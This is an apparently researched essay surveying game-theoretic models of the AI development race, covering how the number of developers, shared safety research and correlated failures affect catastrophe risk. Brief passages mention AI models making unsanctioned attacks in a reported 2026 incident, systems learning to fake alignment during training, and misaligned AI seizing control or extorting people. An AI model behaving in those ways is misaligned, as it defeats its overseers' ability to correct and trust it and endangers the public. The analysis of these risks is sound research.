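They also find that companies that signed before knowing their capabilities would rarely want to drop the clause once they knew them, though a winner would often want a weaker one. Enforcement is the harder problem. The clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so a single refusal blocks it. The calculations assume that the winner pays, but a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt the courts that should enforce its commitment.

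### Developers who copy whatever works

In the original race model, teams earn nothing until the race ends. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) lets teams earn money from intermediate products over many rounds, with a large prize for finishing first. Unsafe teams advance v times as fast as safe ones and save the cost of precautions, but an unsafe team has probability p of suffering a setback and losing everything it has earned. The paper uses evolutionary game theory rather than calculating an equilibrium. It simulates a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

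When the prize is near and large, the population does better with everyone safe if the setback risk p is above 1 − 1/v, where v is the speed of unsafe teams relative to safe ones. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, that threshold is 33 per cent. But copying favours safety only at a much higher risk. In a race between two teams, p must be above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 per cent at the same speed, because a safe team loses the whole prize whenever it meets an unsafe one. Between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe development spreads although everyone would be better off without it.

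For N teams, the 3 in that formula becomes N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), which is about 11.4 for five teams. The upper limit rises to 94 per cent and the lower limit stays at 33 per cent. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, and that team wins. This effect does not reverse as it does in the private-information case, because these teams are equally capable, so a careful team cannot beat a reckless one by being stronger.

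Han and colleagues get the same thresholds for a near prize when a setback also hurts the safe teams in the race. The opposite problem arises when the prize is distant and setbacks are unlikely. Safe behaviour then dominates even though the teams would earn more by taking risks, and extra teams widen this mismatch too. But the model measures welfare by the teams' own earnings, so a risk that is worth taking for them might not be for the public.

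These results assume that any team is equally likely to race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the teams on networks instead. A regular grid changed little, but on networks where a few teams had many rivals and most had few, unsafe behaviour became much rarer under almost all conditions. However, the populations had between 100 and about 1,000 teams, far more than there are frontier developers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests people in a two-player race of this kind, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends to larger groups.

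### Safety as a brake

Most of these models assume that safety only slows a team down. In the original model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by exactly one unit, whatever the team's size, and no discovery reduces that loss. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise assumes that safety reduces capability, and gives governments only two options, a complete pause or a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both overstate the loss from safety work that improves capability enough to offset it.

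The original model's fixed rate of exchange between safety and speed also leaves out what a developer gives up. A team in that model has no staff or chips to divide, and its choice of s does not affect how much anyone learns about making AI safe. According to Gan, in a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the whole industry has a fixed pool of resources, and splitting the industry among more developers shifts that pool toward speed.

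## Models in which developers divide resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI brings "doom", an existential catastrophe, but slows the firm down. Staff and chips are limited, so the firms' resources matter as well as their number.

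### Why a divided pool shifts toward speed

Suppose an industry has 100 units of staff and chips, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of everything the industry spends on speed. Two firms hold 50 units each and spend 30 of them on speed. If one firm moves another unit from safety to speed, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 50.8 per cent. If five firms instead hold 20 units each and spend 12 on speed, the industry's total is still 60, but moving one unit raises a firm's chance from 20 to 21.3 per cent. The gain is larger because each firm starts with a smaller chance of winning and so has more to take from its rivals. Each firm also has less to lose from a catastrophe, because it would give up only a one-in-five chance of winning. If spending 30 units on speed was best for each of the two firms, each of the five will want to spend more than 12.

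These numbers are only an illustration, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find in their model that as more firms divide the pool, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom.

### Racing when winning is a bad bet

Each added firm raises the danger and lowers every firm's chance of winning the prize, so each firm's expected value from AGI falls as the number of firms grows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which this value turns negative, and find that firms still race beyond that point.

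Firms keep racing because quitting does not protect them from a catastrophe caused by a rival's AGI. Suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would be worth −100 to every firm, and would otherwise be worth 100 to the winner. Winning is then worth 40 − 60 = −20 on average. Letting a rival win is worth −60, because the firm shares the harm but not the gain. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0, but no firm can ensure that alone. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

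The three economists use this to explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that slows every firm eases the pressure on each to cut safety, so even a purely self-interested firm might want one. A firm's request for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it would be careful without regulation.

The critical industry size depends on how large the prize is, how bad doom would be and how much danger a given amount of safety spending removes. Nobody has measured these for AI, so we cannot use the model to determine whether an industry with three leading developers is above or below that size.

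Two developers may be enough to produce a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players who race even at an expected loss. Each compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and a larger catastrophe deters neither player. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region" and finds that it widens as the loss from a catastrophe grows.

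This result depends on the strong assumptions that second place is worth almost nothing and that the rival is already racing. According to Tan, in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, two players who have not yet started racing can cooperate stably if the cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Whether two players race to ruin or hold back may therefore depend on whether each still believes that its restraint could affect what the other does. Tan finds that sharing enough of the prize would close the suicide region, as would making players liable for unsafe deployment at twice one player's loss from ruin. However, nobody could collect that liability after an existential catastrophe.

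### Richer firms, mergers and a public project

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also lower the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical market size, because firms can then invest in safety as well as speed, but they raise the risk when the number is above that size.

The reversal probably occurs because firms want AGI sooner if they expect to benefit from it and later if they expect it to harm them. Firms that expect to benefit are impatient, which leads them to neglect safety. If they are well funded, they will get there soon anyway, so impatience matters less and they can take more care. Firms that expect AGI to harm them have one reason to hold back, because doing so delays it. But when all of them are well funded, AGI will arrive soon whatever any one firm does, so holding back delays it very little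 and they have less reason to do it.

A tax on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in a small one. Dziuda suggested to the Harris School of Public Policy that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. In this model, a merger that leaves the industry's total resources unchanged lowers the risk because it reverses the shift toward speed. But if the merger also attracts a lot of new investment and the group is still above the critical size, the extra money pushes the risk up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

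A cautious government project can also help, even though it adds a competitor. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. One likely reason is that losing to a careful winner is less bad than losing to a reckless one, so firms have less reason to hurry. Low enmity has the same effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The effect would be weak if the project had little chance of winning, and it could reverse if political pressure made the project hurry too.

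A private firm can have a similar influence by committing to slower and safer development. In the model, rivals respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, which can leave all of them better off. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* classifies this model, like the original race model, as a static game, so it cannot show whether a firm would keep its commitment after a rival's breakthrough.

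### The price of a month's delay

Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a racing company will accept the delay. In the model, safety research always gets 5 per cent of a company's computing power. The company divides the rest between capability research and serving customers, and it becomes more careful by slowing down.

The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower company knows more when it reaches each level of capability. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level by about 64 per cent. But a slower company also spends more months at each level, and each month carries risk. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in hazard, summed over the whole period,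 from taking one more month. A V of 1 per cent means that a month's delay lowers the total by 0.01.

Four other quantities determine whether a company accepts the delay:

- N is the number of companies.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the amount by which a payoff loses value if it arrives a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 per cent.
- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize. At the value Gan uses, 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.
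- π (pi) is the prize's share of what all the companies will be worth at the end. The prize is three times the value that each company keeps whether or not it wins, which makes π 0.6 with two companies, 0.5 with three and about 0.43 with four.

Suppose all the companies are moving at the same speed and one considers waiting a month. It carries only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the total by V/N. The delay costs it r, because its payoff comes later. It also reduces its chance of the prize. With three companies, that chance falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent, which costs the company about 2.5 per cent of what it can expect to be worth. The general formula for this second cost is κ(N − 1)π/N. The company therefore accepts the month only if

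V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

and multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the company's hurdle, the smallest monthly cut in total hazard for which a racing company will accept a delay. With three companies it is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. When the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent, cutting total hazard by 0.083 lowers that risk by about two percentage points.

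A common rule that delays every company by one month leaves their relative positions unchanged, so no company loses any chance of the prize. The rule also captures the whole of V, and the safety gain needed to justify the delay falls to r, or 0.25 per cent. Racing companies therefore require a safety gain 33 times as large for a month's delay as they would if they decided together.

### Two, three and four companies

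Adding a company raises both terms of the hurdle, Nr and κ(N − 1)π, and a higher hurdle leads to more research and a faster race.

| Companies | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4, racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
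| 3, common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The research shares vary so much because installed computing power doubles every six months. A slow company reaches the later stages with many more chips, which makes up for much of its delay. Halving research from 50 to 25 per cent of compute delays the end of the period by only about four months, from 18 to 22, so a company has to cut research drastically to gain much time. Adding a fifth company changes nothing, because four companies already use everything left after the 5 per cent for safety.

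Going from three companies to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, about a third of the reduction from a common rule for three. A weaker rule that can delay the end of the period by at most a year lowers the risk to 47 per cent, slightly below the risk with two companies and no rule. The strength of the contest matters as much as the number of companies. If a head start counted half as much, three companies would face a 49 per cent risk, which is lower than the risk for two companies in the main case.

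The row for three racing companies reflects the model's inputs, not a finding about the industry. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also has three companies. Gan chose κ so that three companies would spend half their compute on research. The rows for two and four companies show what the model predicts when N changes and these inputs stay the same. If three companies actually spend a quarter of their compute on research, refitting κ gives a risk of 66 per cent instead of 75.

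### If the danger is smaller

Gan also runs the model with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the figure that Samotsvety Forecasting, another forecasting group, gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Three companies again spend half their compute on research, but their hurdle is now 1.7 per cent a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The common rule lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 points, compared with 69 points in the earlier run.

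The main cause of the haste also changes. In the 75 per cent case, removing the reward for a head start lowers the risk to 12 per cent, while keeping that reward but making each company account for all of its own hazard lowers it only to 33 per cent. The share of the gap between racing and a common rule that the reward explains depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the reward explains 65 per cent of the gap in the 75 per cent case and 44 per cent in the 25 per cent case, where the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

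If the danger at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ makes three companies spend half their compute on research, because the shared hazard and impatience alone would lead them to spend more. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for catastrophe, but these do not assume a full-speed race, and Gan argues that an estimate for such a race should be higher. The fit also fails if the period lasts less than about 13 months, because a shorter period makes each month at a given capability more dangerous, so moving past that capability quickly avoids more risk. With κ left at 0.075, three companies in a period of 9 or 12 months spend as much on research as they can.

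### If each company brings its own danger

The table assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same for any number of companies, so adding a fourth company makes the other three less dangerous even if they change nothing. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the incentives. The alternative is to give each company a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the industry's hazard in the three-company case.

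In this version, adding a company no longer reduces the share of its own hazard that each company takes into account. Gan's formula gives a hurdle of 7.5 per cent a month with two companies, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, so each company races hardest when there are three. With five companies, each is as careful as it would be with two, but together they create two and a half times as much hazard. Total risk therefore still rises, at least with the inputs that Gan tried.

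The effect of a newcomer also depends on where its resources come from. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a new firm takes its share from the fixed pool, as a start-up would if it hired staff and rented chips away from existing developers. In Gan's model, newcomers bring their own resources, as a rich technology company might. A merger is therefore closer to the first model, while the drop from three companies to two in Gan's table is more like a developer shutting down and its chips leaving the race.

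### When only one company slows down

Gan calculates that if one of three companies cuts its research to 0.06 per cent of compute, the level a common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. The share is similar for a milder cut. One company that cuts its research to 10 per cent achieves 30 per cent of the reduction from a common 10 per cent limit.

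Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a commitment by one firm can slow its rivals, but Gan shows that rivals do not always slow down. When one company slows, each rival's chance of winning the prize improves. A rival that already had a good chance has less left to gain from speed and slows down, while a rival with a poor chance may now race harder. Gan finds that when one company cuts its research slightly, its rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value a company keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of companies.

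The prize in the main case is three times that value. With two companies the threshold is zero, so the rival slows. With three companies the threshold is three, equal to the prize, so rivals don't respond to a small cut and slow only after a large one. With four companies it is eight, so rivals would speed up if they were not already at their maximum. When one company slows, its rivals are therefore more likely to slow too if the group is smaller. This is an argument for having fewer companies, separate from the hurdle.

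### More safety research in the same race

Gan's model fixes the safety share, so it cannot predict how much safety research a company will choose to do. Companies in the model earn nothing from serving customers, so if they could choose, they would move all the computing power used for customers into safety. Gan imposes a higher safety share on every company and calculates how they respond. If safety gets 25 per cent of computing power instead of 5, racing companies raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, the maximum, and the risk falls only to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk falls to 4.1 per cent.

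Companies also race harder if safety research becomes more productive. When a month of safety research yields 25 per cent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at the old speed. But the companies speed up, raising research to 61 per cent of their compute, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. At the higher yields Gan tested, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk.

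Gan applies this model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Each company still gains as much from a head start, so the model predicts that the accord will not slow the race. The audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more or better safety research. The model does not cover how well the audits would work, or whether an auditor could make a company delay a dangerous system.

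### Publishing every finding at once

In Gan's model, only a common rule or full and immediate publication removes the incentive to race. Publication eliminates the head start, so each company weighs only danger against delay. A company's research then brings every company's arrival forward and adds to a hazard they all share. Each of the N companies bears one Nth of that hazard and gets one Nth of the benefit of arriving sooner, so it balances the two as the whole industry would.

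When every company is at the same frontier and takes the full hazard into account, the hurdle is r for any N, so the number of companies no longer affects how fast they go. In the three-company case, research falls to 0.06 per cent, the level a common rule would set. If the companies keep separate frontiers and only the reward for a head start is removed, research is 0.33 per cent.

Delayed releases and private research would bring back some of the reason to race. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can use published findings. The danger in the model is loss of control, so it does not count harm done by people using published methods. It also omits what customers would pay for better systems in the meantime, which helps explain why the companies in the model are willing to stretch 18 months of progress over almost six years. Companies with investors to satisfy would find it harder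 to wait.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release a system now or test it privately first. The first to release gets a larger market share, but its release also reveals whether its system is safe. If the rival's technology is similar, the rival learns something about the safety of its own system without the risk of releasing it.

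Competition can therefore delay releases as well as hasten them. If the systems are fairly likely to be safe, both firms may release earlier than would maximize their joint profit. As the risk rises, each firm would rather let the other experiment, and the two may release less than would be best for them jointly. At a high enough risk, neither releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. Choi and colleagues also find that premature release becomes more likely as the two technologies become more alike, because the reward for being first is greater when both are likely to be safe together. Frontier developers use broadly similar methods, so this may apply to them.

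The benefit of waiting depends on Choi and colleagues' assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system, after which it does no more harm. This assumption does not hold for the catastrophes in the other models. A developer that sees a rival's chatbot give dangerous advice can correct its own before release, but it cannot learn anything useful from a rival's loss of control if that destroys both companies.

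## Adding up the risk across developers

If one developer's loss of control can destroy everyone, the public's risk is the chance that at least one developer fails. Suppose developer i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe over some period. Suppose also that failures are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. There is no catastrophe only if every developer avoids one, so the combined risk is

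P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If five developers each have a 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all five avoid one is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 per cent, so the combined risk is 9.6 per cent. Adding the five risks gives 10 per cent, which is slightly too high because it counts cases with two failures twice.

Suppose four developers each have a risk of 1 per cent and a careless fifth has a risk of 10 per cent. The combined risk is 13.5 per cent. It falls to 3.9 per cent if the careless developer shuts down, but to 12.7 per cent if one of the careful ones does. The combined risk therefore depends more on which developers leave than on how many. Even if the four careful developers became perfectly safe, the risk would still be 10 per cent, whereas the careless one could bring it down to 8.7 per cent by halving its own risk. If the careless developer merged with a careful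 one, the combined risk would be 3.9 per cent if the merged company were as careful as the better partner and 12.7 per cent if it were as careless as the worse one.

The number of developers still matters, partly because a larger group is more likely to include a careless one. If one potential developer in ten is careless, a group of three has a 27 per cent chance of including at least one, and a group of six has a 47 per cent chance.

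These percentages are invented, and each developer's risk stays fixed as the number of developers changes, as in the version of Gan's model where each company adds its own hazard. If five developers with a 2 per cent risk each became three, the combined risk would fall unless the risk from each of the three rose above about 3.3 per cent.

### When developers fail together

Frontier developers train similar models on overlapping data, so a flaw in one company's system may also exist in the others. Suppose that half of each developer's 2 per cent risk comes from a flaw that all five share, and the other half from its own mistakes. The combined risk is then 5.9 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent if the risks were independent. If all the risk came from the shared flaw, the combined risk would be 2 per cent, the same as for a single developer, and closing four of the five would not reduce it.

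If each developer's own risk stays the same, correlation between their failures lowers the chance that at least one fails but greatly raises the chance that all of them do. The chance that all five fail is about 1 in 300 million if their failures are independent, and 1 in 100 if half of each developer's risk is shared. This weakens any plan that relies on at least one developer getting safety right.

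Correlation also makes a near miss at one developer more informative about the others. In the half-shared example, a failure at one developer raises the chance of failure at any other from 2 to about 50 per cent. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that when a rival's model is found to be badly misaligned, a developer should explain why it does not expect the same in its own models. The theoretical causes of misalignment, such as rewarding the wrong behaviour in training, are not specific to one company's methods.

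Most of the evidence on how similarly AI models fail comes from ordinary test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. After allowing for accuracy, sharing a developer raised agreement on that leaderboard by only about 2 percentage points, so spreading work across companies may make failures only slightly more independent.

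Differences in how models produce their answers may matter more than differences in who makes them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much structure 38 models' answers to open-ended questions had in common, then compared the models' mistakes on ten other benchmarks. Pairs of models with the least common structure still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the pairs with the most.

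Forecasting errors are also correlated across developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But how large such correlations look depends on what they are compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will agree more than expected if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones.

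A wrong answer in a test is also very different from a loss of control. Evidence more relevant to safety comes from UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a July 2026 security incident involving Anthropic's model. It found that other models made the same kind of unsanctioned attack in a range of similar scenarios.

Developers' safety methods may also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven methods of aligning AI with human intentions against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three methods are cheap and fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from ratings by another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including extreme or sudden advances in capability, and systems that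 learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. The comparison rests on theoretical judgement, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. If the comparison is right, five developers using these methods have far fewer than five independent chances of success.

Other dangers are more specific to one developer. A badly configured test or a bribed employee at one does not mean another has the same problem. The true combined risk therefore probably lies between the figure that assumes independent risks and the one that assumes fully correlated risks.

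### Whose care decides the outcome

The formula assumes that any developer can cause the catastrophe. Two other cases are possible. In one, only the winner's care matters, because the first sufficiently powerful system ends the race. In the other, a careful leader can protect the world from the other developers. The table uses the earlier group of four careful developers and one careless one.

| Whose care counts | All five | Careless one leaves | A careful one leaves |
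|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's | 2.8% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Every developer's | 13.5% | 3.9% | 12.7% |
| A careful leader protects against the rest | 7.4% | 2.5% | 12.7% |

In the top row, each developer is equally likely to win, so the risk is the average of the individual risks. Adding developers of average carefulness doesn't change the risk unless it makes everyone hurry. Losing a careful developer raises the risk, because a careless one is then more likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues built their race model on this case. It applies if the winner can quickly prevent rivals from building anything dangerous, or has such a long lead that they give up. If the lead is only a few weeks, it applies only if the winner's system changes the world very fast.

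The middle row applies when attack is much easier than defence, or when a catastrophe can happen during training or internal use, before anyone else could respond. Developers that lose the race but keep working remain dangerous.

In the bottom row, the leader is one of the careful developers, and if it avoids a catastrophe itself, its systems halve the risk from each of the others. If the leader leaves and nobody replaces its protection, the risk rises from 7.4 to 12.7 per cent (last column), even though there are fewer developers. This case is most plausible where defenders can use the best models first, for example to find and repair security holes before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. It is less plausible for an engineered pandemic, since a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

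### Weakest links and best shots

Economists draw a similar distinction between kinds of public good. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good can equal the smallest contribution (a weakest-link good) or the largest (a best-shot good) instead of the sum of all contributions. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the example of city defences. Attackers get in at the lowest point of a single wall, but if a city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

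Preventing an accident that any developer could cause is close to a weakest-link good, but not exactly one, because the four careful developers in the example still add 3.5 percentage points to the 10 per cent risk from the careless one. A published method for making AI systems safe is closer to a best-shot good, since everyone can use the best method and the second best adds little.

Hirshleifer finds that the shortfall in voluntary contributions is less severe with weakest-link goods and more severe with best-shot goods. Nobody can fill in for a weak link, so a contributor who slacks gets a worse result. With a best-shot good, everyone can hope that somebody else will make the effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found strong experimental support for these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

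Varian analyzes how the number of contributors affects a system's reliability when effort costs some of them more than others. In a weakest-link system, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing member, so reliability depends on the member with the highest cost of effort. A larger group tends to include someone with higher costs, which makes the system less reliable. In a best-shot system, the member with the lowest cost does all the work. Reliability therefore improves with group size, because a larger group tends to include someone with lower costs.

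In Varian's model, the number of members makes no difference to a weakest-link system if they are all identical. The number does matter in most race models, because a developer that takes care gives its rivals an advantage, while a member in Varian's model does not.

Varian also finds that making members pay for the harm they cause does not generally produce the right level of effort in a weakest-link system, because a member who receives full compensation for a failure has no reason to help prevent it. A rule that makes members pay only if they fall below a standard of care can produce the right level. For AI developers, this suggests a common minimum standard.

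### The unilateralist's curse

The calculations so far concern accidents, but a developer can also do harm by deliberately releasing something it believes is beneficial. In 1859 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, expecting little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to show why actions that any one member of a group can take alone happen too often.

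In their model, everyone wants only the common good and acts if the action seems worthwhile, but each person's estimate of its value contains a random error. Suppose five developers each consider publishing the parameters of a powerful model. The true value of publishing is −1, and their estimates are spread around it with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that publishing would do good, and the chance that at least one of the five publishes is 58 per cent. That chance is about 50 per cent with four developers and 16 per cent with one.

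This effect occurs even without competition or greed, but greed makes it worse. If publishing also brought each developer a private gain of 0.5, a developer would publish whenever its estimate was above −0.5. The chance that at least one of the five published would rise to 84 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should demand stronger evidence before acting alone. If the true values of possible actions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold for acting is an estimate of 0.54 with two people and 1 with four. With a threshold of 1, at least one of four developers would publish the harmful model about 9 per cent of the time, down from 50 per cent. At least one would still publish a model with a true value of +1 about 94 per cent of the time.

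Sharing information weakens the curse further. If the five developers averaged their estimates, they would make the wrong choice only about 1 per cent of the time, because independent errors tend to cancel. A binding majority vote would be wrong about 3 per cent of the time. These remedies work less well if all five rely on the same mistaken study or the same AI adviser. Their errors are then similar, so they seldom disagree and the curse is weak, but none of them can correct the shared mistake.

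Pooling information may also be impractical, because developers may not know who else is considering the same action and the information is sometimes dangerous to share. Bostrom and colleagues add that people often disagree even after seeing the same evidence. The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. For example, an agreement that needs everyone's consent can fail because one developer wrongly thinks it is harmful.

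Some history counts against the proposal. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many valuable advances came from people who defied the majority, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. Neither reply is enough to show whether AI developers are now too deferential or too bold. The historical objection is stronger when someone exposes a hidden danger than when someone releases a system that nobody can withdraw.

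### Another draw from the urn

Unlike the unilateralist's curse, a related argument for having fewer AI projects does not require people to disagree. In a reply to an essay by the research organisation Forethought on whether to merge Western AGI projects, a reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws and a higher chance of drawing a misaligned one. Racing increases both the share of misaligned balls and the number of draws, but extra projects would add danger even without racing.

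The argument assumes that one misaligned system can do more harm than an aligned one can prevent. The reader doubted that an aligned system would offer much protection if a misaligned one appeared three months later, because killing people or seizing control seems easier than defending against it. The reader's examples included engineered pandemics and extortion.

The reader applied similar arithmetic to theft. If hackers had a 50 per cent chance of stealing a single merged project's system, they might have only a 33 per cent chance against each of three smaller projects, because they would have to divide their effort. Their chance of at least one success would still be 70 per cent. Three projects would be safer than one only if dividing the effort cut each chance below about 21 per cent.

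One of the essay's authors answered that a single good project might rescue the others. It could find a way to align powerful systems and share it, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to misaligned systems that seek power, or show that safe development can be profitable. Suppose each project has a 40 per cent chance of solving alignment, and so a 60 per cent chance of failing. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one fails is 99 per cent, but the chance that all five fail is only 8 per cent. Five projects are therefore much riskier than one if any failure is fatal, but much safer if one success protects everyone. If all five would succeed or fail together, the risk is 60 per cent either way.

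The reader thought a shared solution would have a 75 per cent chance of meaningfully changing the risk, but doubted that a company would give such valuable knowledge to its competitors. Convincing evidence of danger would help mainly if a government then stopped the other projects, which the reader regarded as another form of centralisation. In the essay, "centralisation" means only a single project training the most capable models, so the disagreement is partly about terms.

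The number of projects is also an imperfect measure of the number of draws, since one project may train many systems. The reader wanted a single controlled process that would inspect each system and use the aligned ones for safety research before drawing again. A merged project that kept training new models at full speed would lose much of the benefit of this process, while several projects under a strict common rule might gain some of it.

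The author expected a good project to be more likely to rescue the others at current capability levels and for the next few years. That could reverse once AI systems could design world-ending weapons.

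## What a developer gains from its own safety work and from its rivals'

One careful project can protect the others only if it discovers something they can use and shares it with them. Much safety work doesn't do this. A company that adds a filter to its chatbot, or trains it not to give dangerous medical advice, protects its own customers and reputation but not a rival's customers. Alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, can help every developer because a method that works on one model may work on others.

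Alignment research is a public good only if the developer publishes it and rivals can use it on their own models. A tool for reading the internal workings of one model may need rebuilding before it works on another. Some alignment work also helps the developer sell its model. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, keeps it closer to what users want.

The field has moved toward work that protects deployed products. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the share of safety papers on interpretability and other ways of understanding models fell from 55.9 per cent in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025. The combined share for robustness, defence, capability control and the study of threats rose from 18 to 60 per cent. These figures cover universities as well as companies, and a smaller share does not mean fewer papers. Other developers can also use many defensive findings. Some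 questions attract little work because they belong to no single product. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of papers on AI safety and AI ethics, found only six that connect the two fields on whether individually safe systems are also safe together.

### Why developers pay for too little shared research

Suppose each of N developers values the total amount of published research, G, at b·ln G. Here b is the developer's stake in the problem, and the logarithm makes each extra unit of research worth less than the one before. Each developer pays for its own contribution, g, so its payoff is

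b·ln G − g.

One more unit of safety research costs 1 and is worth b/G to the developer that pays for it, where G is the total research funded by all N developers. Each developer stops paying when G reaches b. Since all of them can use the research, they fund only b in total. The extra unit is worth Nb/G to all the developers combined, so if they decided together, they would continue until G = Nb.

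The effect of adding developers depends on whether each has a fixed stake or they all divide a fixed total. The table compares the two cases, with a stake of 30 each or a total stake of 30.

| Developers | Stake of 30 each: funded | Stake of 30 each: joint optimum | Total stake of 30: funded | Total stake of 30: joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 10 | 30 |
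| 6 | 30 | 180 | 5 | 30 |

If each developer's stake stays fixed as more developers enter, total safety work stays level but falls further below what they would choose jointly. If they divide a single stake, total safety work falls as 1/N, where N is the number of developers. Stakes are closer to fixed if a developer's leaders mainly fear for their lives, because another company does not make anyone's life less valuable. They are closer to divided if the leaders mainly fear losing future profits, since each new company takes a share of those. Both calculations leave out the public's stake, so even the level developers would choose jointly is too low for society.

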